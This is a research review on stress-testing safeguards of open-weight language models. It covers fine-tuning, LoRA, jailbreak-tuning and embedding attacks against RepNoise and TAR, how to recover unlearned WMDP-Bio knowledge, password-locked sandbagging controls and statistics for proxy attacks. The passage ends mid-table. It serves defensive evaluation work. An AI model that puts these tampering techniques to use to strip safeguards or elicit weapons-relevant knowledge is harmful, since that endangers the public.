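In 2024 two research teams released defences designed to survive fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers are close to random noise. TAR, short for Tamper Attack Resistance, does something similar, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested TAR against 28 attacks and described it as the first method to prove robust under testing of that rigour.

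Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the attacks on the released models. RepNoise's original code kept the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the best run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

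Qi and colleagues tested the TAR defence on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. TAR's developers had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before the defence was applied.

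Suppose an attack works on 40% of runs, depending on the order of the examples. An evaluator who runs it once will miss it 60% of the time, but one who runs it five times will miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Five failures in a row still leave a lot of doubt, because an attack that works on 45% of runs would fail five times in a row about one time in 20. Even a 10% success rate matters, because a real attacker can keep trying, and ruling it out with the same confidence takes 29 failures in a row.

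Three other changes had large effects:

| What Qi and colleagues changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| They replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used library | Attacks on both defences became more consistent and generally more successful |
| They raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later | An erratic attack on TAR became reliable |
| They put the test questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full written answers | The first version of TAR scored over 45% instead of about 25%, without any fine-tuning |

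The change in learning rate worked because of a weakness in how TAR resisted the attack. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the TAR model produced very large gradients and the training loss spiked. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that they broke the model, making the attack appear to fail. When they lengthened the warm-up, so that the learning rate rose from near zero over 100 steps instead of 30, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy. An evaluator who sees the loss spike should therefore check for a problem in the training run before crediting the defence.

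TAR's developers had also reported an average over their 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Both teams found that LoRA broke the defence, but only two of the 28 attacks used it, so it hardly affected the average, even though those two attacks were the ones that mattered for a bounding claim.

### Searching for the strongest attack on each model

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the search for good settings part of the test. They ran nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text from books. Three fine-tuned it on harmful examples, one with full fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one in French. Another three used versions of Murphy and colleagues' jailbreak-tuning. The last attack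 optimised a short sequence of embeddings without changing the weights.

For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials, using earlier results to choose the next settings. It varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range and the number of training steps from 16 to 1,024. It also varied the prompt format, how the learning rate changed during training and, for LoRA, the number of added weights.

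After each trial, Hossain and colleagues rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, an automated scoring method. They also tested the model's general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. They discarded any trial that cut the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

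Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The score is the average rating of the answers, not the share of requests that succeeded. The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning that presents harmful requests as educational. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning on harmful examples and 0.81 for LoRA. An evaluator who ran only that form of jailbreak-tuning would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven models, where a different attack did best.

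Such strong attacks are better for bounding a model's worst-case behaviour than for ranking models. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90, which makes them hard to tell apart. A weaker attack might separate them better, but developers could also tune their defences against it more easily.

A search of forty trials may not find the strongest attack. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials for each of three versions of the LoRA attack. Letting the search choose between optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, did not help. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. A search can therefore stop improving because it has exhausted the options it was given, even though a stronger attack exists outside them.

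The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate what its settings usually achieve. To correct for this, an evaluator can rerun those settings with new random seeds and requests not used in the search.

### Checking that the model still works

The limit on lost ability matters because fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but can't help with much. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Some defences deliberately make the model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

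Evaluators can also mistake low ability for safety. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base had 0.84. But the two refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Evaluators can spot this by reporting refusals separately from answer quality.

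Comparing the model before and after the attack isn't enough either, because the defence may already have damaged it. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five defended versions. But it had cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The TAR model failed to give the letter that the exam asked for in 22% of its answers, but a more flexible grader that credited correct answers in other forms raised the score only to 24%. Qi and colleagues found that the updated version of TAR often gave nonsensical answers even to questions as basic as "What is microbiology?"

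A percentage limit also becomes unreliable when the starting score is low. Ten percent of 18% is 1.8 points, and a score of 18% on 560 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Whether a successful attack on the TAR model counts could therefore depend on chance.

### What the mild embedding attack means for a bound

On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the embedding attack increased harmfulness much less than fine-tuning did. However, Hossain and colleagues tried only one configuration of the embedding attack, taken from earlier work, with 20 embeddings and 100 optimisation steps, because each run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Their results therefore compare a single attempt at the embedding attack with the best of 40 attempts at fine-tuning.

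This is a reason not to treat the result of an untuned latent attack as a ceiling, though it doesn't show that latent attacks are inherently weak. The subset argument applies only to the *best* embedding attack, and one run with fixed settings is unlikely to have found it. The result also doesn't show that jailbreaks would beat the embedding attack, since none of the nine attacks worked through text alone. Fine-tuning may have scored higher partly because it can do things that no prompt can.

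A proper search would also take a lot of computing. Forty trials of the embedding attack would use as much as 280 to 320 fine-tuning runs, so the proxy could hardly be called low-compute. Until someone has done that search, an evaluator who wants an upper bound should run both kinds of attack and use the higher success rate.

Fine-tuning alone can also miss danger. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested models with safeguards against fine-tuning, using well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three sets of harmful requests. If a fine-tuning attack fails on a model like these, the evaluator can't infer that jailbreaks will fail too.

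### Following the attack from start to finish

Many evaluations test a model only before and after fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead tested 11 models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. They measured safety as the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model got wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. At step *t*, the *tamper resistance score* is:

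TRS(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

The area under this curve is the *tamper resistance integral*. A model whose safeguards collapse at step 400 scores higher than one whose safeguards collapse at step 50, even if both end in the same state. Because the score multiplies the two measures at each step, a model must be safe and capable at the same time to score high.

Safety and capability did not decline steadily, and some models temporarily recovered. Suppose a fine-tuning attack succeeds on 5% of requests after 100 steps, 60% after 200 and 20% after 300. An evaluator who tested only the final model would report 20%, although an attacker could have stopped at 60%. For a bounding claim, the peak success rate is therefore more useful than the integral, provided the model still has its general abilities at the peak.

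The integral needs careful reading even when it is used only to rank models. Llama 3 8B with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe the defended model as outperforming the undefended one, but the gap is only 0.005, and halving the number of examples in each training step changed the undefended model's score by 0.022. The two models also come from different releases of Llama.

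TAR came last, with a score the paper gives as both 0.145 and 0.161. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers, and the high safety figure is weak evidence of how much knowledge it contained.

### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a sample that a working laboratory test should detect. The simplest equivalent for a proxy attack is the undefended model. If fine-tuning can't elicit the capability from that model, its failure on the defended version is no evidence that the defence works. An attack that succeeds on the undefended model may still miss a capability that something is actively suppressing, so an evaluator also needs to try the attack on a model with a known hidden ability.

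Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned it without using the password to see how much of the hidden ability came back. The same procedure gives a simple measure of a proxy attack:

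recovered share = (accuracy after attack − accuracy when locked) / (accuracy with password − accuracy when locked)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 60% with the password, an attack that brings it to 55% has recovered 90% of the hidden ability. An attack that brings it to 35% has recovered only half, so an evaluator should not put much weight on that attack's failure elsewhere.

Fine-tuning usually did well on this test. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but examples from subjects outside the locked material worked poorly.

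The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it improved but often remained well short of its full ability. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but gives the model no good examples to copy. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. An evaluator who can't obtain expert answers about a dangerous subject could face the same difficulty.

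Passing this control is weaker evidence than failing it. The locked models had learned a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a capability hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. In a toy experiment, small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models given it later by fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. A good control should therefore hide the capability in a way that resembles the defence under test.

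### Eliciting knowledge without teaching it

A fine-tuning attack can also succeed for the wrong reason, by reteaching the model knowledge that unlearning had erased instead of bringing out knowledge that was only hidden.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) separated the two possibilities by splitting the facts that a model was supposed to forget into two sets. They fine-tuned the model on one set, *T*, and tested it on the other, *V*, which couldn't be worked out from *T*. For example, learning that one event happened in 1948 doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated event. If training on *T* restores the answers to *V*, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

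They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using separate datasets of historical dates, general exam questions and questions about dangerous knowledge. Each attack trained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They compared the result with the original model after the same training:

recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after training on *T* / accuracy on *V* of the original model after training on *T*

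For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the supposedly erased knowledge was still there.

The formula counts correct guesses as recovery. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that guesses every answer has a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies corrects for this. With the same 80% baseline, a recovery rate of 88% falls to about 83%, so the main conclusion would still hold.

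To check that *T* didn't teach *V*, Deeb and Roger made up birth years for invented people, then took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on *T*. Its best accuracy on *V* was 31.2%, only slightly above guessing. This is a *negative control*, a case where a sound attack should find nothing.

They also used the birth years to build a positive control for unlearning. They taught the model the facts by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The facts must still have been in the first half, but accuracy fell to 35%. Training on *T* brought it back to 83%.

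An attack like this can still miss knowledge. If a defence hid each fact in a different part of the model, revealing some facts might not reveal the rest. The method also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practice on one problem helps with the next.

Qi and colleagues used a related test that doesn't require a list of separate facts. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's accuracy on WMDP-Bio also largely recovered after fine-tuning on material that its developers did not intend it to forget. Neither set of examples should have contained the missing knowledge, so the models had probably kept it. If they had not recovered, the result would have been harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on harmless examples may be too weak an attack to recover hidden knowledge.

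### A checklist for the evaluator

- Confirm that the attack works on the undefended model and on a model with a known hidden ability, and report the share it recovers.
- Search over settings separately for each model, with the same number of trials for each.
- Run several kinds of attack, and report the highest success rate as well as the average.
- Look for spikes in the training loss, and try a longer warm-up if they appear.
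- Repeat the strongest attack with new random seeds and fresh requests, and report every run.
- Measure general ability before and after the attack, and compare both results with the undefended model.
- Test the model at regular intervals during the attack, and report the peak.
- Keep the tested knowledge out of the training examples, and run the same attack on a model that never had that knowledge.

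## Testing the proxy across many defences, with a worked example

A well-run proxy attack shows how one model responds to that attack. To learn whether the result predicts anything about jailbreaks, an evaluator has to repeat the measurement across many defences, counting each defence as one trial.

These steps adapt what biostatisticians do with drugs:

1. Define the class of defences and list its members before running any attack. The class might be methods that fine-tune a chat model to refuse harmful requests. The list should include methods that never worked well enough to publish.
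2. Apply each defence to a fresh copy of the same base model. Pick one finished version of each by a rule that ignores the attack results, such as taking the last checkpoint.
3. Split the harmful requests at random into two halves, one for the proxy and one for the held-out jailbreaks.
4. Run both kinds of attack on the undefended model and on every defended one.
5. Subtract each defended model's success rates from the undefended model's. Defence *i* now has two numbers: the cut in proxy success, *xᵢ*, and the cut in held-out success, *yᵢ*.
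6. Fit a straight line that predicts *y* from *x*, and work out how far from the line a new defence could fall.
7. Leave out one defence, refit the line to the others, and predict the missing result. Repeat this for every defence.

An evaluator who defined the class of defences after seeing the results could drop any defence that didn't fit the pattern. For the same reason, the evaluator needs to choose between the average and the strongest held-out jailbreak before seeing the results.

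Using one base model means differences between the cuts come from the defences. It also limits the conclusion to that model, so the study needs repeating on others. Every cut starts from the same undefended success rate, so an error in that rate shifts all the points together. The undefended model is therefore worth testing on more requests than any defended one.

### Eight defences

Suppose an evaluator tests eight defences and gets these invented results, in percentage points:

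| Defence | Cut in proxy success | Cut in held-out success | Cut predicted from the other seven | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | 23 | +12 |
| 6 | 40 | 25 | 33 | −8 |
| 7 | 50 | 30 | 43 | −13 |
| 8 | 60 | 55 | 39 | +16 |

The line fitted to all eight is *y* = 2.2 + 0.74*x*, so each extra 10 points off the proxy's success predicts about 7 points off the jailbreaks'. *R²* is 0.78, which looks strong. The evaluator wants to predict a ninth defence, though, and the 95% prediction interval for its held-out cut is:

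2.2 + 0.74*x* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)²)

Here *s* is the typical distance of the defences from the line, 8.4 points, and *n* is the number of defences, 8. The average proxy cut, x̄, is 28.75 points, and the sum of squares is 2,737.5. The multiplier *t* is 2.45, compared with 1.96 for a very large number of defences, because eight defences give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

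For a defence that cuts proxy success by 20 points, the line predicts a held-out cut of 17 points, but the interval runs from −5 to 39, so the defence might make held-out jailbreaks slightly more successful. For a 40-point proxy cut, the interval runs from 10 to 54. The lower end crosses zero at a proxy cut of about 26 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026), a review of blood cancer trials, describes reading the threshold off a regression in the same way.

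Four of the eight defences cut the proxy by less than the 26-point threshold. All four reduced held-out success, but an evaluator who had only the proxy results could not have claimed this with the same confidence. The threshold is this high partly because the collection is small. If the evaluator knew the line and the scatter exactly, and they equalled these estimates, the threshold would be about 19 points.

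The threshold also depends on how much risk the developer accepts. When the lower end of a 95% interval is zero, there is a 2.5% chance under the model that the defence doesn't help. A developer who accepts a 10% chance would need a proxy cut of only about 15 points. An *R²* of 0.78 doesn't show what cut is needed, yet medical researchers often report *R²* without a threshold. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed 91 studies of one cancer surrogate, and only 19 of them reported a surrogate threshold effect.

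### Leaving out one defence at a time

The line in the example was fitted to the same eight defences it describes, so its errors are smaller than they would be for a new defence. The average error is 6.8 points. When the evaluator predicts each defence's result from a line fitted to the other seven, as in the last two columns of the table, the average error rises to 9.3 points.

Leaving out a single defence can also change the fit substantially. The slope ranges from 0.56 to 0.85, and the threshold from about 24 to 31 points, depending on which defence is left out. Without defence 8, *R²* falls to 0.64.

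*Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real World Evidence* (2021) gives a pass mark for this test in medicine. For a valid surrogate, the 95% intervals should contain the observed effect in at least 95% of the left-out studies. The intervals have to allow for measurement error in the left-out study, because nobody observes its true effect.

All eight defences pass, but this is weak evidence. The intervals extend 21 to 29 points either side of the prediction, so only a very misleading proxy would fail. If the intervals contained only 80% of new results and the eight tests were independent, all eight would still pass about 17% of the time.

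### Why checkpoints are not separate trials

An easy way to get more data points is to save several checkpoints of each defence during training, as Che and colleagues did. These checkpoints help show how a method develops, but they are not independent trials of different defences.

Suppose the evaluator in the example saved each defence eight times and, in the extreme case, all eight copies gave identical results. The slope and *R²* would stay the same. But a standard program would treat the 64 points as 64 defences, so the surrogate threshold effect would fall from 26 points to 17 even though the evaluator had learned nothing new about how defences differ.

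Checkpoints from the same method differ mostly in how much of the same training they have had. Both attacks may become less successful as that training continues, so plotting one success rate against the other could give a neat line for that method. Another method could still lie far from that line. A drug trial would have a similar problem if researchers measured the same patients every week and counted each week as a new drug.

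Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for its cost, the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

In this formula, *n* is the number of measurements in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight checkpoints per method and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 6.6, so 64 checkpoints give about as much information as 10 independent models. The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide for the slope of a line.

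Adjusting the standard errors for clustering doesn't fully solve the problem when there are few methods. According to *GYROval*, the usual adjustment needs about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 it gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. It is safer to use one version of each method or average its checkpoints' results into one data point. In the leave-one-out test, the evaluator should remove all of a method's checkpoints together. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, recommends that researchers always name the unit they treat as independent. Its example is four models tested on three tasks, which many papers would report as 12 results.

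Medical researchers sometimes split trials too. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, cites a minimum of ten trials for estimating trial-level association. It had only two, so it divided them by region into 28 units. Splitting by region is easier to justify than splitting by checkpoint, because each region had different patients. But regions that test the same treatment can't show what happens with a different one. The eight-defence example also falls slightly short of the ten-trial minimum.

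### From drug trials to language-model products

Schultzberg, of Spotify, published the closest precedent for this design in October 2026. In one example, a company revises its customer-support agent, and a judge model scores a sample of the new agent's replies offline. But the company wants to know whether more customers will get their problems solved without a human or a second contact within seven days, which takes a live experiment to measure.

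The company collects past changes for which it has both results. It then adopts a new change if the change is at least, say, 90% likely to help, drops it if it is at most 10% likely to help, and otherwise tests it in a live experiment.

To calculate the probability, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a joint normal distribution. Let μ_S and μ_T be the average offline and live effects, Ω_SS and Ω_TT their variances, and Ω_ST their covariance. If the company measures an offline effect of *x*, with noise variance σ², the live effect has this mean and variance:

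*m*(*x*) = μ_T + Ω_ST(*x* − μ_S) / (Ω_SS + σ²)

*v* = Ω_TT − Ω_ST² / (Ω_SS + σ²)

The change qualifies when *m*(*x*) is at least 1.28 standard deviations (1.28√*v*) above zero. More noise in the offline score flattens the line and widens the uncertainty, so the threshold rises. With Schultzberg's invented figures, a change must improve the offline score by at least 2.94 points. About 14% of changes would qualify, 6% would be bad enough to drop, and the other 80% would still need an experiment.

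The calculation also assumes that the company knows the averages and variances. When Schultzberg estimated them from sets of 100 simulated past changes, aiming for a 5% error rate among accepted changes, one set in five produced a rule with a higher error rate. With 400 past changes per set, the share fell to 6%. No one has even 100 independent defences, so an evaluator should expect larger errors.

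### Prentice's condition does not settle the question

Schultzberg proved that Prentice's condition and trial-level association can each hold without the other. For the first half of the proof, let *Z* be 1 for a defended model and 0 for an undefended one, and let *S* and *T* be numerical scores for the proxy and the jailbreak. In comparison *i*:

*S* = δ*ᵢZ* + noise

*T* = (*cᵢ*/δ*ᵢ*)*S* + separate noise

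The defence affects *T* only through *S*, so Prentice's condition holds in every comparison. On average, the defence changes *S* by δ*ᵢ* and *T* by *cᵢ*. Suppose independent fair coin tosses determine whether δ*ᵢ* is 1 or 2 and whether *cᵢ* is 1 or −1. The effect on the proxy then gives no information about whether the effect on the jailbreak is good or bad.

This is possible because the condition applies to one comparison at a time. The multiplier linking the two effects can differ for every defence, and can even change sign. An evaluator could therefore confirm the condition perfectly for eight defences and still be unable to predict what the ninth would do.

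The other half of the proof has a simple equivalent for attacks. Suppose each defence lowers both attacks' success rates by the same number of percentage points, but whether one attack succeeds on a request is unrelated to whether the other does. One defence lowers both rates from 60% to 30%. Among the requests where the proxy fails, the jailbreak works on 60% for the undefended model and 30% for the defended one. Knowing whether the model is defended therefore helps predict the jailbreak's success even after the proxy result is known. This violates Prentice's condition, even though the proxy predicts each defence's effect on the jailbreak's success rate exactly.

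In a set of breast cancer trials, a surrogate was strongly linked to individual patients' outcomes, but treatments' effects on the surrogate had almost no link to their effects on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* discusses these 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which the surrogate was the disappearance of the tumour by the time of surgery. Patients whose tumours disappeared had less than half the rate of relapse, other serious events or death (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across the trials, however, treatments' effects on the surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on that outcome (confidence interval 0 to 25%).

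### Noise can hide a link or create one

Random error in the two measurements normally makes a real association look weaker. Schultzberg shows that the observed *R²* approaches:

observed *R²* = κ_S × κ_T × true *R²*

Each κ is the *reliability* of a measurement, meaning the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. In the customer-support example, the offline effects have a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so κ_S is 0.8. For the live effects, both variances are 0.09, so κ_T is 0.5. A true *R²* of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the company might discard a useful test.

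The remedy is to subtract the known noise variances from the observed variances before calculating *R²*. In simulations with 200 changes, a true *R²* of 0.5, and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53.

In the eight-defence example, suppose the evaluator used 200 requests for each success rate. If the results for the two versions of the model were independent, each cut would have a standard error of at most 5 points, or a noise variance of at most 25. The observed variances of the cuts are 391 and 276, so the reliabilities are at least 0.94 and 0.91. With the noise at its maximum, the corrected *R²* would be about 0.92. With only eight defences, that figure is very uncertain. The correction also doesn't make the ninth defence easier to judge, because its proxy result will still contain noise.

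Noise has the opposite effect when the errors in the two measurements are correlated. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) simulated sets of ten trials in which screening had no effect on either late-stage cancers or cancer deaths. A regression of one estimated effect on the other still found a statistically significant link in 94% of the sets. Both estimates came from the same people, and late-stage cancer is more often fatal, so a group that happened to get more late-stage cases also tended to have more deaths.

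An evaluator could create this problem by running the proxy and the jailbreaks on the same requests. If the sample happened to contain many requests that a particular defence handles well, both cuts would look too large. The third step splits the requests to avoid this. The evaluator can still run both attacks on every request to check Prentice's condition, then use the proxy results from one half and the jailbreak results from the other in the regression.

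Schultzberg's simulations suggest that correlated errors are more dangerous than underestimated noise. When the reported standard errors were 20% too small, a true *R²* of 0.60 was estimated as 0.34, and the rule became stricter than necessary. The same *R²* was estimated as 0.98 when the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and the rule then accepted more bad changes than it was meant to.

### Judges that treat the two versions differently

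Testing more requests reduces random error but does nothing about a biased judge. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions of a model, it shrinks every measured effect by the same proportion, which leaves the direction and *R²* unchanged. Schultzberg's example of unequal accuracy starts with a change that raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly approves 5% of bad replies from either version. It recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's. The reported shares are:

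old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. A larger sample would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

A defence can lower an attack's measured success just by making harmful answers harder for the judge to recognise. Suppose a jailbreak works on 60% of requests both before and after the defence, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers before the defence and 80% afterwards, the reported success rate falls from 56% to 50%. The same judge usually scores the proxy, so the proxy's success would also seem to fall. Across many defences, these shared mistakes could create an association between the two attacks' measured success rates, and splitting the requests would not remove it.

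*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that judges' accuracy varies with the model and the attack. The researchers compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels. On plain harmful requests, one widely used judge was right about 45% of the time for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for those from a larger Gemma model. These figures probably overstate the overall error rate, because they come from a balanced set of answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the easy refusals. The researchers did not test defences, but they warn that a defence that makes models produce gibberish instead of harmful text could make judges even less accurate.

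The evaluator can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers from each version under each attack. If the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes, the estimated true rate is (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). For the new customer-support agent, that gives (58.3 − 5) / (87 − 5), or 65%, which matches the true rate.

A rough limit on the judge's inconsistency is much less useful than labels. If Schultzberg's company knew only that the judge's accuracy changed by at most 3 points between versions, both on good replies and on bad ones, the reported loss of 0.25 points could mean anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2.

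### Mixing classes can produce a false association

Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes. Within each class, the offline effect is unrelated to the live effect, and both have a variance of 1. Both effects average −3 in one class and 3 in the other. Pooling the classes adds 9 to each variance and gives a covariance of 9, so *R²* becomes 9² / (10 × 10), or 0.81. This association comes entirely from the difference between the classes' averages.

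An evaluator could get the same result by pooling data from refusal training and unlearning. If refusal methods lowered both attacks' scores by about 10 points and unlearning methods lowered both by about 50, the pooled line would slope upwards even if the proxy were useless for choosing between two unlearning methods.

Pooling also causes errors when the link is real in only one class. In a simulation, Schultzberg combined a class with an *R²* of 0.72 and another with 0.02, which gave a pooled value of 0.27. In the weaker class, 10.6% of the changes accepted by the pooled rule were not beneficial, although its limit was 5%. Schultzberg recommends testing whether the slope is the same in each class, but with four defences per class, that test would detect only very large differences.

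Selecting defences by their results can be just as misleading. If researchers publish a defence only when it resists fine-tuning, the published defences cover a narrower range of proxy results than researchers obtained. This can make the association look stronger, although one might expect it to look weaker. In Schultzberg's example of a collection screened this way, the noise correction subtracts more variance than the screening leaves, and a true *R²* of 0.6 appears as 1.

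### A test in which nothing qualified

Schultzberg tried the method on headline experiments from the media site Upworthy, which had randomly assigned visitors to see different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 independent comparisons remained. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the live outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

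Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise could not explain a weak result. Even after correction for noise, *R²* was only 0.023. To qualify, a new headline would have needed to raise the clarity score by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 headlines went to a live experiment.

The poor association is not surprising, because a clear headline may satisfy a reader's curiosity without a click. Schultzberg chose the mismatch partly to show that a precise measurement can still be a bad surrogate. The test is evidence that the method can reject a useless score, but it does not show whether a score aimed at clicks would have done better. Schultzberg also treats the pooled figure only as an illustration, since the headlines fell into ten classes with 9 to 27 comparisons each.

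### Which assumptions hold for attacks

The noise correction also works for attack evaluations if the evaluator counts all of the noise, including the variation between runs of a fine-tuning attack. Testing more requests doesn't reduce that variation, so the evaluator has to estimate it from repeated runs. The evaluator can also make the errors independent by using separate requests and having humans check the judge. Attack evaluators have one advantage over Schultzberg's company, which is that they can run the proxy and the jailbreak on the same request and check Prentice's condition there. The company has no shared unit for that check, because its offline scores describe replies and its live outcomes describe customers.

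The straight line and the normal distribution fit attack data less well. A defence cannot cut an attack's success rate by more than the rate without the defence. If fine-tuning, the proxy, works on 95% of undefended requests and a jailbreak works on 40%, a defence can cut fine-tuning's success by up to 95 points but the jailbreak's by only 40, so the line must eventually flatten. A model designed for yes-or-no results handles these limits better, but it needs more defences than a simple line to give stable estimates.

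The strongest assumption in the paper, according to Schultzberg, is that the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones. This is harder to satisfy for defences, because developers invent new kinds and may design them with the proxy in mind. Even when nobody games the proxy, an association can weaken as circumstances change. For advanced bowel cancer, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports an *R²* of 0.98 between effects on tumour progression and effects on survival across ten trials, from a time when patients had few other treatments. A later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments had become available, found an *R²* of 0.46.

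The assumption that the evaluator can observe the true endpoint fails most clearly. Schultzberg's company can run a live experiment whenever it is unsure, but an evaluator cannot test whether results on held-out jailbreaks will hold for future ones, however many defences it includes.

An evaluator can get a partial check by leaving out attacks as well as defences. For example, they could fit the line using only jailbreaks made of computer-generated gibberish, then use it to predict how much each left-out defence reduces the success of jailbreaks that build up over a conversation. If the errors are much larger than they are for new gibberish attacks, the 26-point threshold applies only to the kind of jailbreak that produced it.

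## How well tampering attacks have predicted attacks held out of the test

Che and colleagues came close to the design just described. They attacked their 65 unlearned models with six tampering attacks and five input-space attacks, and compared how much dangerous biology knowledge each attack recovered. Some tampering attacks predicted how well the input-space attacks would do. Others almost always recovered more knowledge than the input-space attacks but were poor predictors of their success. An evaluator who wants both a prediction and a bound may therefore need two different proxies.

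### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The models included the 64 checkpoints from eight unlearning methods and a version of TAR that its developers had released. The five held-out attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, PAIR and a handwritten introduction that presented the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts.

The tampering attacks included an embedding attack, a latent attack on the fifth layer, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one with LoRA and one that changed all the weights. The two milder attacks were fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and pruning, which deletes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least.

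For each method, this table shows the checkpoint with the best balance between forgetting biology and keeping general ability. The figures are accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%:

| Defence | How it works | No attack | Strongest prompt | Strongest tampering attack |
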